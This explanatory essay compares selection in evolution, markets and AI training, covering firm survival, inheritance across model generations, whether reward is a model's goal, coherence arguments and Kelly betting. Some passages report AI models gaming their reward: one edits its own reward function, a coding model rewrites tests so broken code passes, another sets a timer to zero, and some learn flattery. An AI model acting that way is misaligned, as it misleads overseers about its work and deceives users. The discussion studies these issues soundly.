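The shift of workers between firms accounted for 57% of productivity growth in French textiles and 51% in British computers and electronics. In Germany, its contribution was negative in both industries, meaning that workers moved toward less productive firms.

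The last column comes from a more direct test of whether productive firms grow faster. Productivity explained less than a fifth of the differences in sales growth, and nearly all of that came from changes in productivity. A firm whose productivity rose by 10% in a year typically grew about 2 percentage points faster, but a firm that was always twice as productive as its rivals had almost no advantage in growth. If we take productivity as fitness, this contradicts the replicator equation, in which the fitter type gains share for as long as it stays fitter.

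Dosi and colleagues suggest that the equation may still hold within narrower markets. A Fiat 500 doesn't compete with a Ferrari, so comparing their makers' productivity doesn't help much in predicting which will grow, but a maker that becomes more efficient gains on its closest rivals. They couldn't test this because they had no data on individual products. The effect of productivity changes may also be overstated, since a surge in demand can raise a firm's sales and its output per worker at the same time.

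A larger gap in the study is that it leaves out bankruptcy, the most obvious form of market selection, because its data did not show whether a firm had closed or had only stopped appearing in the records. Earlier work suggests that about half of new firms close within five years. Studies of the US and Israel estimate that this turnover adds little to productivity, while a study of Canada estimates that it adds considerably more.

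*Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) followed American firms founded in 2004 through their first eight years. More productive firms were more likely to survive, but productivity explained only a modest part of the variation in survival. Selection on growth was stronger in services, in low-tech industries and in industries not dominated by a few firms. Manufacturing data may therefore understate how strongly markets select in the rest of the economy.

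Profitability had no significant effect on survival and a negligible one on growth. This is a problem for Alchian's argument that profit decides which firms last. A weaker version might still hold, in which firms that run out of money close but extra profit makes little difference to the survival of the rest.

*Theories of market selection* (Fontanelli, 2023) points to large and lasting differences in productivity among firms. These differences also suggest that selection is weak, since strong selection would tend to remove them.

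Dosi and colleagues split improvement into shifts between firms and changes within firms, which closely resemble the selection and transmission terms of the Price equation. In biology, transmission usually lowers fitness, because most mutations that affect fitness are harmful. In these firms, transmission accounted for most of the improvement, because people change their companies on purpose. A forecast of how an industry will develop therefore has to consider what firms are learning as well as which ones are growing.

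### What a training step keeps

Each step of gradient descent starts with exactly the parameters that the last step produced. When $w$ went from 1 to 1.8 in the earlier one-parameter network, the next step started at 1.8. This doesn't require anything to die or reproduce, whereas natural selection requires some organisms to leave more offspring than others.

Training also keeps what the model learns by trying things. If a model discovers a useful method during reinforcement learning, the update changes the same parameters that the next step starts from. A mouse would have to write its knowledge of the maze into its own DNA to do the same. But in ordinary use the parameters stay fixed, so a model loses what it picks up in a conversation unless it saves notes or its developers later train it on a record of it.

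Weight decay, a common rule that pulls every parameter slightly toward zero, makes $r$ a little less than 1. Suppose it removes 0.003% of each parameter at every step. A parameter that nothing else affects then takes about 23,000 steps to lose half its value. If training on the data adds a constant amount $s$ at each step, the parameter levels off at about 33,000 times $s$. Where a parameter is still useful, the gradient of the loss counteracts the decay, much as selection removes harmful mutations from a gene the animal still needs.

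A network can inherit its parameters at every training step and still lose an ability. Suppose the one-parameter network has learned that an input of 2 should give 6, so $w$ is 3. Engineers then train it only on a new example, where the same input should give 4. Each step starts from an exact copy of $w$, but with the same step size as before, it closes 40% of the remaining distance to the new answer and leaves 60%. After five steps, $w$ is about 2.08, and the network's answer has moved 92% of the way from 6 to 4.

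Real networks have many more parameters, so they can often learn something new without losing what they learned earlier. The forgetting that Abdi and colleagues observed shows that new training can still erase some earlier learning. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old training data with the new.

### What passes from one model to the next

All of this concerns the training of one model. When developers build a new generation, they often start again from random parameters. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* describes this as training "from scratch", without reusing the computation that went into earlier models. Developers also release several models built on one pretrained network, and those share most of what the network learned. A model trained from scratch inherits no parameters, but it can still inherit from earlier models through data, distillation and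 code.

A new model can inherit traits from older models by training on text they wrote. Anything rare in that text can be lost along the way. If an older model uses some fact in one of every 1,000 documents on average, and developers collect 1,000 of its documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. A successor trained only on those documents could not learn it. This resembles the loss of a rare gene through genetic drift, except that developers can go back to the original human text, while a population of mice has no earlier copy of its genes to return to.

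In distillation, developers train a new model to imitate an older one's outputs, often including the probability the older model gave to each possible next token. Suppose that, when asked for the capital of Australia, the older model gives Canberra a probability of 90% and Sydney 8%. The new model learns the right answer, along with some of the older model's tendency to confuse it with Sydney. Developers can train the new model only on answers that a checker marks correct, but if the older model adds flattery to its correct answers, the new model learns the flattery too.

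The code for a model's design, training method and reward function is copied exactly from one generation to the next, except where engineers change it. A flaw in the reward function can therefore produce the same bad behavior in several generations, even though no model learned it from another. If two successive models both flatter users, the newer one may have learned to do so from the older one's text, or the same kind of training may have rewarded flattery both times. Removing the older model's text from the training data would help only in the first case. Biologists have a similar problem separating causes when they measure heritability, because children resemble their parents partly from sharing a home with them.

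Inheritance could become less predictable if AI systems design their own successors. In the model in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026), each AI proposes new programs that may have little in common with it. An AI's fitness is the amount of computing power that people decide to give its descendants.

Average fitness does not have to rise in this model. If each AI designs only one successor, and each successor is worse than the last, selection has no alternative to favour. An AI's long-run success depends more on its descendants than on itself. Suppose design A doubles its share of computing power in one generation, but its descendants hold steady. Design B and all its descendants increase their share by half each generation. After ten generations, A's line has doubled its share, while B's has grown 58-fold.

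Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest level the AIs can reach under two conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every AI must have at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, one whose descendants stay just like it. That chance can be small. Suppose 1% of the successors of a design with a fitness of 2 are locked copies, and every other line grows by a factor of 1.5 each generation. After 17 generations, the locked copies will have overtaken a rival line that began a hundred times larger.

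This shows a limit of the earlier formula, which assumed that every offspring loses the same fraction of past gains. If most offspring lose all past gains but a few keep them all, the average fraction kept is tiny, yet those few can preserve an improvement indefinitely. AI programs are easy to copy exactly, so a low average resemblance between generations would not by itself stop improvements from accumulating under selection.

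Harris's model also leaves out communication between AIs. Developers can train a model on text that a competitor's model generated, so a trait can pass from one line of models to another and survive after the first line ends.

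## Where the selection target sits and who sets it

Inheritance limits how much a process can build up, and the selection target determines what it builds toward. It is roughly true that evolution optimised humans for reproduction, that training optimises an AI for reward, and that markets optimise firms for profit. These statements describe the processes, so it doesn't follow that humans want as many children as possible, that the AI wants reward, or that the people who run firms care only about profit.

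### Measure, material, actor and goals

Discussions of selection often fail to distinguish four things: the measure that determines which changes last, the material that the process alters, the actor that does things in the world, and the goals the actor tries to achieve.

| | Measure | Material | Actor | Actor's goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | Reproduction | Genomes | A person, whose brain learns during life | Food, sex, friends, children and much else |
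| Gradient descent | Loss or reward | The model's parameters | The same model | Disputed |
| Market selection | Realised profit | Market shares | People inside firms, who also alter the firms | Money, status, a quiet life, a cause |

Human evolution affects behavior indirectly. Selection changes genes, genes build a brain, and the brain then learns for decades without changing the genes. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, an online discussion from 2023, that evolution mostly shaped the learning algorithm, including what the brain finds rewarding. He adds that others, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, think learning during life matters less. Gradient descent acts more directly, because it changes the same parameters that produce the model's next answer.

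In a market, profit affects a firm's size, but a person has to change how it operates. A supermarket that loses money shrinks or closes, but it stocks its shelves differently only if a manager decides to.

We can't work out the last column from the others. *Two notions of a goal* separates success metrics, which a learning process uses to change an agent, from target states, which the agent acts to bring about. Once developers stop training a model, no success metric changes it any more, but it still acts on whatever goals it has. People never stop learning, so success metrics keep changing them while they act on their goals.

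### Profit without a profit motive

Alchian made this distinction for markets in 1950, in a section headed "Success is based on results, not motivation". Firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, whatever their reasoning. The profit doesn't have to be the largest possible, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs.

Even a very long run of success may not be evidence of skill. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins. Each pair plays until the player who won the first toss has lost the lead. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. The leader in each of those pairs would have stayed ahead for a decade without any skill. A firm that has lasted a century could also have survived by luck, and we can't tell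 without knowing how many firms started.

Penrose had objected that people run firms deliberately. In 1955, Levallois recounts, she proposed an alternative in which firms are still inclined to grow, but their growth depends on what people want, usually profit. Her objection is a good one about where new practices come from, since people change their companies on purpose. But Alchian used the model without motives only as a starting point, then added imitation and deliberate trial and error. Her objection also doesn't refute the narrower claim that a given profit keeps a firm alive equally well whatever its owner wanted.

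### Is reward what a trained model wants?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made a similar claim about reinforcement learning in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target". Suppose engineers train a cleaning robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, such as those for recognising a crisp packet and picking it up. The robot later learns that the button causes these changes. Turner argues that it still has no reason to press the button, because training strengthened its tendency to bin rubbish, not a desire for button presses.

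Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. Selecting agents for high reward does not guarantee that they will be reward optimizers. If a robot earns reward for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training favours "reach red objects" just as strongly as "get reward".

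Sam Ringer's *Models Don't “Get Reward”* explains that in standard reinforcement learning, the reward only determines how the update changes the model's parameters, and the model never receives it. Ringer compares this to asking 100 dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do, so that later generations sit on command although no dog ever got a biscuit. We tend to picture training instead as a dog that sits because it wants a biscuit.

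Turner also argues that a reward function need not describe what its designer values. *How can reward be unnecessary as a ground-truth signal about alignment?* gives the example of teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs. The trainer rewards the dog for lifting its front paws slightly because this helps it learn to stand, even though the trainer doesn't care about slightly raised paws.

Turner uses evolution in an unusually safe way. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans do not try to maximise it, so "we selected for X, therefore we got something that pursues X" is not a valid inference. One counterexample is enough to refute a general rule, even if evolution and AI training have little else in common. The two processes would have to be much more alike for us to predict what an AI will want based on what humans want.

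The strongest objection, which Gwern Branwen makes in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, is that a training method can produce a learner that does pursue reward. Evolution can't plan, yet it produced people who plan how to win at Go. Likewise, a simple update rule could produce a network that predicts which actions will earn reward and chooses them. Some AI systems also search for reward by design. For example, if a program generates 16 answers and returns the one that a reward model scores highest, the reward model is part of the system that chooses the answer.

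Turner has accepted part of a different objection. The 2022 argument assumed that a model would have no information about reward early in reinforcement learning, so training could not strengthen thoughts about it. But language models' pretraining data already includes text about reward. In *2025-Era “Reward Hacking” Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner therefore calls reward optimization more likely than before, while still predicting that it won't arise spontaneously. Turner cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a Claude model toward editing its own reward function, which it did in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a strong general desire for reward in that model, but Anthropic has since released much more capable ones.

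Commenters on the 2025 post asked whether the distinction matters in practice. A coding model that rewrites the tests so that its broken program passes is cheating, whether it wants reward or wants the tests to pass. The difference would matter for choosing safeguards, because protecting the computer that stores the reward signal becomes much more important if a model wants the signal itself. But the boundary can be unclear. Engineers told one AI to make a program run faster, and it altered the timer to return zero. One commenter saw this as tampering with the measure, and another replied that the timer only feeds information into the measure, as a camera would.

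### Is fitness what evolution selects for?

Kaj Sotala makes a parallel claim about biology in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. Suppose a breeder has 100 moths and wants light ones. One gene affects colour, and it comes in a light and a dark version. The breeder keeps every moth that looks light enough:

| | Moths | Moths that breed |
|---|---|---|
| Two light copies | 36 | 36 |
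| One of each | 48 | 36 |
| Two dark copies | 16 | 8 |

If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the original 120 light copies become 5,400 and the 80 dark copies become 2,600. The light version has a fitness of $5{,}400/120 = 45$ and the dark version $2{,}600/80 = 32.5$. Sotala argues that it would be odd to say the breeder was optimising the moths' fitness. The breeder was optimising colour, and the fitness values measure how strongly the breeder selected for it.

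The arithmetic of selection stays the same if birds remove the moths. When soot blackened English cities, dark moths were harder for birds to see and became common, and when the air cleared, light moths became common again. "Fitness" just names whichever trait is spreading. In Sotala's view, selection had one target and then the opposite one.

*Concepts of fitness and selection* argues that fitness measures the intensity of selection under all four of its main definitions, which would explain why biologists can state the theory of evolution without mentioning fitness. Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* describes a long-running split between philosophers who define selection by differences in fitness and those who define it by the causal role of a trait.

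According to one reply to Sotala, cause and effect run in different directions in breeding and in nature. A breeder could pick a colour at random, and moths of that colour would then have more young because the breeder chose it. In the wild, dark moths had more young because they survived better on sooty trees, not because birds chose a colour for the population, so survival and reproduction explain the colour. On this view, it is reasonable to call colour the target in breeding and reproduction the target in nature.

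Another reply uses the example of fur. Selection favours long fur in a cold climate and short fur in a warm one. In both climates, it also favours the rule "long fur if cold, short fur if warm", and some animals have coats that change this way. A rule that covered every possible environment would amount to "do whatever increases fitness". Animals don't carry such a rule because it would require too many genes and too much brain tissue. A dragonfly's brain, for example, is too small even to represent the idea of fitness.

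Sotala suggests that an AI trained on one steady target should hold to it more reliably than humans hold to fitness, because what evolution favoured kept changing. The same reply applies. Even a steady target favours every trait that matches it in training, so the AI may learn whichever of those traits is simplest.

It is also unclear whether AI training is steadier in the relevant sense. Each step of gradient descent lowers the loss on one batch of data, and the next batch may push the parameters elsewhere. When DeepMind's AlphaGo learned the board game Go, tactics that beat weak opponents stopped working as the opponents improved, although winning remained the measure throughout. Sotala replies that selection sometimes reverses completely. Bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote spread until all their rivals are immune. The toxin then wastes energy, and eventually the antidote does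 too. Once no bacteria have the antidote, the toxin becomes useful again. This differs from Go, but selection favors the toxin only when it leads to more descendants, so the example supports calling reproduction the lasting measure.

A comment on Sotala's essay applies the same idea to reward. The simplest reinforcement learning methods change the parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

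Here $a$ is the action the model took, $R$ is the reward, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the last term is the direction that makes that action more likely. Doubling the reward doubles the step but doesn't change its direction. The comment concludes that reward measures the strength of an update and is not the target.

Both descriptions are right at different scales, since reward multiplies each update and many updates together increase it, but neither fact determines the model's goals. In the earlier model, suppose one behaviour earns 1, another earns 0.5, and the model is equally likely to choose either. Let $\theta$ be the log of the odds of choosing the better behaviour, and let $\alpha = 1$. When the model chooses the better behaviour, $\theta$ rises by 0.5. When it chooses the worse one, $\theta$ falls by 0.25, so that single update strengthens the worse behaviour. The average update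 is still a push of 0.125 toward the better one.

### When someone chooses the target

AI developers pick the text, the tasks and the reward, and they decide how much weight each task gets. In nature, nobody chose reproduction as the measure or decided which species should count. The blogger tailcalled points out in *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* that evolution also produced bacteria and trees, which arguably make up more of life than humans do. Whether evolution got what it selected for therefore depends partly on which organisms we count.

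A 2026 response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues that training resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. Its test case is dogs, which turned out rather well, judged by what breeders selected for. Humans controlled the conditions in which dogs bred and favoured animals that behaved well around people. Dogs now release oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, when they see human faces, and they have smaller adrenal glands and lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves. Many breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked, and the exceptions are mostly breeds that people selected for aggression.

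Breeding is closer to AI training than natural evolution is only in that a person sets the measure. Selection still changes a genome, while the actor is a brain that learns during life. Human learning changes the brain that acts, as training changes the model that acts, but nobody can choose what the brain finds rewarding. The response includes this limitation, along with the point that the brain sometimes rewards cruelty and cheating. Its argument is that AI training combines the advantages of breeding and human learning, because it changes the actor directly and uses a measure that people choose.

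By that argument, developers have more control over the measure than over the result. Suppose a breeder, who can see only behaviour, wants dogs that are calm around strangers and selects those that don't growl. One gene makes dogs less afraid, and another only suppresses the growl. Selection favours both equally, but the second produces frightened dogs that bite without warning. The same problem appears in Sotala's example, where 8 of the 80 moths that looked light enough to breed had two dark copies of the gene.

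Most rewards in AI training also depend only on what the model outputs. Gradient descent computes how each parameter affects the score, which no breeder can do for a gene, but it does not show whether a kind answer came from concern for the user or from a prediction of what graders like. Developers have some advantages over breeders. They can study a network's internals and test thousands of copies in situations they have invented.

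People can also choose the wrong measure. *Against proxy* cites Goodhart's law, an idea from economics that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, illustrates the problem with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. If a company rewards a chatbot for answers that users approve of, and users approve of flattery, even training that works perfectly will produce flattery. Natural selection can't make this mistake, because nobody intended it to produce anything else.

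Dogs are also limited evidence because they have always been less capable than their breeders, who could confine or kill a dangerous animal at any time. The 2026 response itself expresses doubt that a superintelligence with a dog's psychology would be safe, because it might care deeply about having good owners and replace humans with better ones.

### A philanthropist's firm

Suppose three bakeries start with the same capital and each earn 10% a year on it. One owner spends half the profit on yachts, and another gives half to charity. Both reinvest the rest, so their firms grow by 5% a year. The third owner reinvests everything, so that firm grows by 10% a year and after 20 years has about 2.5 times as much capital as either of the others. Market selection therefore works against taking money out of the firm, regardless of what the money is for.

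Seeking profit may not be the best way for a firm to survive. In the model in *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), owners maximise the expected value of their dividends and keep only a limited reserve in the firm, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. A philanthropist who leaves more money in the business could outlast them.

The philanthropist's motives matter if they change how the bakery operates. Higher wages might reduce its profit, or raise it by keeping good bakers. Market selection then acts on the difference in profit. So Alchian's claim doesn't imply that surviving owners will have a random mix of motives, because some motives may lead to more profitable decisions than others.

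### A model that can state its own objective

A language model can explain next-token prediction and write out the formula for its own loss. This shows that it has the concept of its training objective, but not that it pursues that objective. A biologist can likewise define genetic fitness precisely without wanting to maximise it.

Having a concept of the selection target could influence which goals training produces. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not attach a desire to it. A language model begins reinforcement learning with concepts of both reward and what its developers intended. Suppose it can reach the same correct answer by reasoning about what graders will like or about what the user needs. The update can strengthen whichever reasoning the model used, and the reward does not favor either, since both lead to the same answer.

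Reading a model's written reasoning may not settle which goal it has. Turner points out that when a model writes about getting a higher reward, it might mean only that it is trying to do well, it might be copying how AIs talk in its training data, or it might be pursuing reward as a means to something else. A better test would make the goals conflict. Turner would count a model as a reward optimizer if it chose reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time in varied situations, without being told or specifically trained to do so, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself.

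### An objective that changes midway

Branwen's main example against Turner is a choice between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. A simple network with no memory learns to choose left 99% of the time, and then engineers swap the rewards. If training has ended, the network keeps choosing left, because it learned to pull a particular lever and never had the reward as its goal.

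If training continues, the network first has to unlearn its habit. Progress is slow at first because the network almost never tries the right lever. If its single parameter is the log-odds of choosing the right lever and the step size is 1, it needs about 110 steps to get back to even odds.

A network that carries information from one round to the next and receives its past rewards as input behaves differently if it has trained through many swaps. After a new swap, it may pull the wrong lever about five times and then change to the other one, although its parameters stay fixed. Branwen concludes that this network does pursue reward, even though the same training method produced it.

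The example shows that this kind of training can produce reward-seeking behaviour, but not that the second network wants reward in any rich sense. Branwen notes that a one-line program could replace it by repeating the last choice while rewards are good and switching when they aren't. A harder test would change more than the rewards. For example, if a light came on above the lever that was about to give a reward, a planner that understood the light could use it at once, while the one-line program would ignore it.

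Most chatbots are trained first to predict text and then to earn reward. Engineers can replace the objective in a day, but the new training starts from the parameters that the old objective produced. Suppose a model learned from novels to imitate a resentful character, and no reinforcement learning task brings that character out. The reward then does not directly train the model out of imitating it, and the right kind of prompt may still elicit it.

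## Whether any selection process must produce rational agents

The selection target would matter less if strong selection produced the same kind of agent whatever it selected for. Some writers on AI safety expect roughly this, arguing that an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources, so evolution, markets and training should all tend to replace it with a rational one. By "rational" they usually mean maximising expected utility. Such an agent gives every possible outcome a value, weights each value by the outcome's probability, and takes the action with the highest total.

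### Selection theorems

Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) turns this idea into a research programme. A selection theorem is a result about what kind of agent a selection process will favour in a broad class of environments, whether the process is natural selection, AI training or competition for profit. Such a theorem might show that the agent will act on probabilities, or that it will have several goals instead of one.

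Many of these theorems prove that one strategy does better than another, without mentioning selection. Anyone who applies them to a selection process has to assume that the process can find the better strategy. Wentworth lists this assumption in a follow-up, *Some Existing Selection Theorems*.

A few of the theorems concern an agent's internals. In the "gooder regulator" theorem, a system observes the world, stores a summary in a small memory, and only later learns which task it faces. If the tasks are varied enough, the best summary is the set of probabilities that Bayes' rule gives. For example, a farmer who doesn't yet know whether tomorrow's job is haymaking or planting needs to remember the chance of rain, not each cloud he saw. However, the theorem assumes that the system already has a separate memory and a part that uses that memory to act.

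### Preferences that go in circles

The best-known candidate for a selection theorem is the coherence argument, which holds that an agent with cyclic preferences can lose all its resources. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) illustrates it with an academic in 1955 who could be a full professor on $5,000 (contract A), an associate professor on $5,500 (B) or an assistant professor on $6,000 (C). The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth $500 less pay, but prefers C to A, because a $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the difference in rank.

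The academic starts with contract A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The academic now has A again but has lost $60, and the dean can repeat the trades.

An academic who knew the dean's plan could pay for C and then stop. But foresight doesn't help if the dean arranges the offers differently. Suppose the dean first offers A for a fee of $20. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer B for nothing, and if the academic refuses that too, the dean will offer a free choice between C and A. The academic reasons backwards:

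1. In the last choice, C is better than A.
2. Refusing B therefore means getting C, and B is better than C.
3. Refusing to pay therefore means getting B, and A is better than B, even after paying $20.

So the academic pays $20 for a contract that was available for nothing.

### What punishes a cycle

Selection removes cyclic preferences only if something makes them harmful to whoever holds them. In a market, other traders do this by profiting from each swap, but only when the preferences are about things that people trade.

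An animal can exhaust itself without anyone exploiting it. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, about someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and wastes a lot of money on taxis. A bird that kept circling between three trees would waste energy, and selection would favour birds that stayed put if the waste reduced the number of offspring enough. In a population of 10,000, chance outweighs selection when the fitness disadvantage is much below 0.005%.

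Training penalizes cyclic preferences only if the relevant inputs occur and the model's response lowers its score. Some training could even reward them. Suppose three graders rank three answers in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A model rewarded for picking the majority's choice from each pair does best by copying this cycle, because any consistent ranking gets at least one pair wrong.

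Some apparent cycles are harmless. A camel that walks from water to food and back to water loses nothing, because eating makes it thirsty. *Some Existing Selection Theorems* notes that coherence theorems often assume away internal states like thirst, and that they may require the agent to have a resource like money. A reader's review of Wentworth's essay adds that the theorems assume preferences that never change and cover every pair of options.

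In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) argues against the assumption that an agent's preferences cover every pair of options. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. The agent isn't indifferent between the egg and the album, because an indifferent agent would prefer the egg with the extra dollar. No pair of values for the egg and the album fits these preferences, so the agent can't be maximising expected utility.

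This agent could swap the egg for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. It can avoid this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Thornley also checks the theorems that writers on AI cite. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, states that agents maximise expected utility if and only if their preferences satisfy four axioms. It doesn't show that agents who violate the axioms lose anything.

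Gustafsson rejects rules like Thornley's, arguing that a rational choice depends only on the options still available. That may be a good principle of rationality, but selection doesn't enforce it. If an agent's memory of past offers stops it from wasting money, a process that removes wasteful agents won't remove it.

Financial markets are hard to exploit but have no single set of preferences. *Some Existing Selection Theorems* compares them to committees. Suppose two business partners, one who prefers Leeds and one who prefers York, must both agree before they move. If they start in Leeds, they refuse £100 to move to York, and if they start in York, they refuse £100 to move to Leeds. Nobody can drain them of money by moving them back and forth, although no single ranking of the two cities explains both refusals.

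### How much to bet

Selection processes also differ in how much risk they favour. Suppose a bettor can repeatedly stake any share of their money, at even odds, on a bet that wins 60% of the time. Staking everything each round maximises expected wealth, multiplying it by $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ each time. But the chance of having any money left after ten rounds is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%.

Staking 20% multiplies wealth by 1.2 after a win and 0.8 after a loss. Over many rounds, wealth therefore typically grows by a factor of $1.2^{0.6} \times 0.8^{0.4} \approx 1.02$ per round.

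| Share staked | Expected gain per round | Typical growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 100% | 20% | Ruin |

The Kelly rule recommends the 20% stake, which leaves a typical bettor with about £750 after 100 rounds. The rule shows that bettors who act as if they want long-run growth will end up richer than those who don't, but not that anyone ought to want it.

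A perfectly consistent bettor can therefore lose to an irrational one. If a cautious person always stakes 10% of their money and a superstitious person always stakes 20% because 20 is a lucky number, the cautious person will typically have less than 1% as much money as the superstitious one after 1,000 rounds. Blume and Easley report that rational traders in asset markets can similarly lose out to traders whose rules no rational person would use.

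Evolution can favour the Kelly rule too. Suppose 60% of years in a desert are wet, and a seed that sprouts leaves two seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one. A seed that stays in the ground survives until the next year. A variety whose seeds all sprout at once dies out in the first dry year, while one in which a fifth of the seeds sprout each year grows by about 2% a year.

The cautious variety does better here because a drought hits every plant at once. If each seed had an independent 60% chance of rain, a large population of the bold variety would grow by 20% a year and the cautious one by 4%. Similarly, traders who reinvest their winnings do best by limiting their stakes, but an investor with money in hundreds of unrelated ventures can gain from ventures that each take large risks.

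Reinforcement learning can also favour the largest stake. Suppose each training episode gives a model £100, lets it bet once, and rewards it with the money it has at the end. If it stakes a share $f$, its average reward is $100 + 20f$, so gradient ascent raises $f$ to 1. Losing everything in 40% of episodes doesn't prevent this, because each episode starts with a new £100.

Longer episodes don't change which stake has the highest average reward. If the model bets 100 times and its reward is its final wealth, staking everything is still best on average. But that average comes entirely from episodes with 100 wins in a row, which occur less than once in $10^{22}$ attempts. No training run would include one, so in practice training would favour smaller stakes. Developers who wanted the 20% stake could reward the logarithm of final wealth.

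Pretraining does use a logarithm. The usual loss on each token, called log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which is how a bettor's wealth compounds. Suppose a forecaster bets £60 on a win and £40 on a loss, in line with the true probabilities. This is the same as staking £20 on a win, because the rest cancels out. A bettor who always divides their wealth according to their forecasts has, after $T$ rounds,

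$$\ln\frac{\text{final wealth}}{\text{initial wealth}} = T\ln 2 - \text{total log loss}$$

The 60% forecast has an average log loss of 0.673, which is about 0.02 below $\ln 2$ (0.693), so wealth grows by about 2% per round, as before. A forecaster who is certain of winning has an infinite loss the first time they're wrong, just as the bettor who stakes everything is ruined the first time they lose.

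Pretraining with log loss favours accurate probabilities and heavily penalises false certainty. The model need not be cautious when it later acts, because log loss scores its predictions of text and not its decisions.

### Do markets select for profit maximisers?

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms prosper and expand when they happen to behave as a well-informed profit maximiser would, while other firms lose resources. If so, economists can assume that firms maximise profit even if no manager does the calculation. The argument holds only if some firms behave like maximisers to begin with and those firms are the most likely to survive.

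Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, proved that profit maximisers can be the least likely to last. In their model, a philanthropist's firm could outlast a maximiser's because the maximiser keeps only a limited reserve. Each extra pound of capital brings a smaller return, so beyond some level the owners do better to take the money out.

Suppose a firm gains £1 million in 60% of years, loses £1 million in the others, and pays out anything above a reserve of £3 million. Starting with a full reserve, it lasts about 21 years on average. If it started with the same reserve but never paid anything out, it would have a 70% chance of surviving for ever. Dutta and Radner show that a firm can pay steady dividends and still have some chance of surviving for ever, if the dividends stay below its average earnings.

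A firm that doesn't maximise profit can still attract investors. If the market return is 8% and the firm could offer 12%, its owner can promise investors 8% and use the difference to build up reserves. This works only if competitors can't copy the most productive firms without limit. If they could, every funded firm might have to maximise profit, and all of them would eventually fail.

Cautious firms may take a long time to outnumber maximisers. In the example above, they take almost 300 years if 100 maximisers and 10 cautious firms, which never pay out, start up every year. The model also leaves out takeovers, which might put cautious firms under new owners.

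In their 2002 paper, Blume and Easley do find selection for profit maximisers. Their model has no random losses, and firms can grow only by reinvesting. If two owners are equally patient and one firm consistently earns a higher return, it drives out the other. However, returns depend on prices, and prices change as firms grow. In one of their examples, four firms make two goods from the same raw material. If we call the goods left and right shoes, each unit of material yields:

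| | Left shoes | Right shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Firm 2 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Firm 3 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Firm 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Firms 1 and 2 are the efficient pair. If firm 1 gets nine-tenths of the material and firm 2 gets the rest, they make 0.905 left shoes and 0.19 right shoes per unit of material, which is more of both than firm 3 makes. But people want shoes in pairs. When firm 1 grows too large, there are too many left shoes and their price collapses. Firm 2 then grows until the same happens to right shoes.

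In the extreme case, only left shoes are worth anything in one period and only right shoes in the next. Firm 1 earns 11% more than firm 3 in the first period and a third less in the second, so it ends up 26% behind. Wealth compounds, as it did for the bettors, so large swings do lasting damage. If people are reluctant enough to substitute one good for the other, firms 3 and 4 drive out both efficient firms. Firms 1 and 2 could prevent this by merging, because a single owner would divide the material between them sensibly.

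### Do markets select for accurate beliefs?

A capital market would let investors move money out of a firm before its bad period. It would also let a badly run firm survive for as long as mistaken investors had money to put into it.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found that complete markets select for accurate beliefs. A market is complete when people can trade claims on every possible event at every date. Traders give up wealth in futures they think unlikely for more wealth in futures they expect, so those who expect the right future end up with the wealth. Because traders also choose how much to save, their attitudes to risk don't affect who survives.

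Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, give each trader a survival index. In the simplest case, where each day's outcome is independent of the others, it is

$$s = \ln\beta - \sum p \ln\frac{p}{b}$$

Here $\beta$ measures patience (how much the trader values consumption tomorrow compared with today), $p$ is the true probability of each outcome, and $b$ is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum is the extra log loss from having the wrong probabilities. A trader whose index is below the highest loses nearly everything in the long run. Complete markets therefore rank equally patient traders by the same measure that pretraining uses for predictions.

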